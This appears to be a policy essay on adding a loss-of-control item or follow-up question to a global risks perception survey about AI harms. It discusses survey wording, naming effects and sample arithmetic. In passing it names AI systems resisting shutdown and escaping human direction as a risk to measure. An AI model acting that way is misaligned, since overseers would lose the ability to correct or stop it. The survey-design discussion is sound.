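The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most advanced models who sign it agree to assess four specified risks, which do not include job loss: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The code describes loss of control as people no longer being able to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

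These documents don't measure how worried people are, so they can't replace a survey. But they weaken one possible excuse for leaving loss of control off the Forum's list, that it can't be defined briefly. The EU's wording would fit in a survey item, and people could understand it without technical knowledge.

### Whether to split the AI item

The main reason to split the AI item is that different harms need different remedies. Experts in the Delphi study expected practical safeguards to almost halve the chance of a catastrophe from AI pursuing its own goals. Safety tests and limits on what a model may do could plausibly achieve that. But Saeri and colleagues argue that technical safeguards on models can't solve problems such as power concentration or unemployment, which call for competition policy and labour protection.

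Many of the Forum's respondents may have no informed view on loss of control. A hospital director in Peru can judge whether unemployment is getting worse, but she may never have thought about whether an AI system could resist being shut down. If the Forum asked respondents like her to rate that risk, it might report their guesses as scores with two decimal places.

But the same objection applies to much of the current list. Few respondents are experts on collapsing ice sheets, but the Forum asks everyone about them because it wants to know how decision-makers perceive the danger. Her guess about AI is also part of the present score, where readers can't see it. A "don't know" option would reduce the problem. The UN offers one in its question on timing, and Saeri and colleagues let experts skip the subjects they didn't know.

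There is stronger evidence that naming a risk raises people's estimates of it. Researchers gave a higher probability when the question named loss of control than when it covered every cause. If the Forum added "AI systems operating outside human control" to its list, some respondents would probably score it highly because the phrase is frightening.

Leaving a harm unnamed also affects the answers, though. The Forum names automation in its item on unemployment and cybercriminals in its item on cyber insecurity, so respondents are already reminded of those dangers. In the Delphi study, where all 24 risks were named, loss of control did not rank first. Naming a danger may inflate concern about it most when the survey leaves competing dangers unnamed, which is an argument for naming several AI harms or none.

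Survey length is also a practical problem. The UN discarded 511 of the 1,786 responses to its 2024 survey, or 29%, because people had completed too little of it. Saeri and colleagues kept to 24 categories because more "would have multiplied expert burden". But a single extra item would add two scores to the 66 that GRPS respondents already give, an increase of 3%. Replacing the AI item with six narrower ones would add ten, which is harder to justify.

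New items also interrupt comparisons over time. If the Forum replaced the AI item in the next edition, nobody could tell whether a fall in rank was due to calmer respondents or to the missing harms. Keeping the old item and adding a new one only partly solves this. Some respondents who now express their fear of losing control through the AI item would use the new one instead, so the old item's score could drop although nobody had become less afraid. The Forum has accepted such breaks before, for instance when it separated AI from other frontier technologies, but this time it can avoid one.

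### A follow-up question

The smallest change that would work is to leave the 33 risks as they are and add one question after the severity scores. Respondents who score AI 6 or 7 over ten years already get the question about remedies, and they could see one more:

*Which of these did you mainly have in mind when you scored AI?*

- people losing their jobs or income
- false or misleading information
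- people using AI to commit crimes or attack others
- a few companies or states gaining too much power
- AI systems making mistakes
- people no longer being able to direct, correct or shut down AI systems
- something else, or nothing in particular

This would revive the follow-up that the Forum asked in its 2023 survey, but with published counts.

About half of the 1,105 people who scored severity in 2025 gave AI a 6 or 7 over ten years, so roughly 550 would see the question about which harm worries them. Suppose 110 of them choose loss of control. The next year, another 110 people, who had scored AI at 4, become alarmed about loss of control and score it 7. The average for AI rises by 0.3, and the number choosing loss of control doubles to 220. If deepfakes had alarmed those people instead, the average would still rise by 0.3, but the number choosing loss of control would stay at 110 and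 the number choosing false information would jump. Readers could tell the two cases apart, so the survey would register concern about loss of control.

The Forum should report the results as a share of everyone who scored severity. As a share of only those who saw the follow-up, loss of control's figure would fall from 20% (110 of 550) to 17% (110 of 660) in the deepfake year, and journalists might report that fear of it had declined. Its share of the whole panel would stay at 10%. With a panel of this size, a year-to-year change of about 2.5 percentage points would be too large to attribute to chance.

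The question would take each respondent perhaps 20 seconds, or about three hours for all 550. Analysing the answers would mean counting the ticks for each of seven boxes. Because respondents would answer the question after scoring the risks, naming loss of control could not inflate the AI item's score, and the ranking would remain comparable with earlier years.

The question itself should also be short, because even expert panels misread complicated questions. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argued that respondents to the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had probably misunderstood a long question about AI progress, partly because nothing reminded them what they were estimating. The institute corrected the text of its report but maintained that the main findings held.

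Some respondents might also tick loss of control because it sounds more serious than what they had in mind. The Forum could check by giving a random half of the 550 a blank box instead of the list. If 20% chose loss of control from the list but only 5% wrote anything like it in the box, the list would have prompted many of those choices. The check would require reading about 275 short replies.

The follow-up would miss people who fear losing control but fear unemployment more, and those who score AI at 5 or below. Showing it to everyone who scores AI would include the second group but double respondents' total time to about six hours. To count the first group, the Forum could let people tick two answers, although the counts would then be harder to compare with one another.
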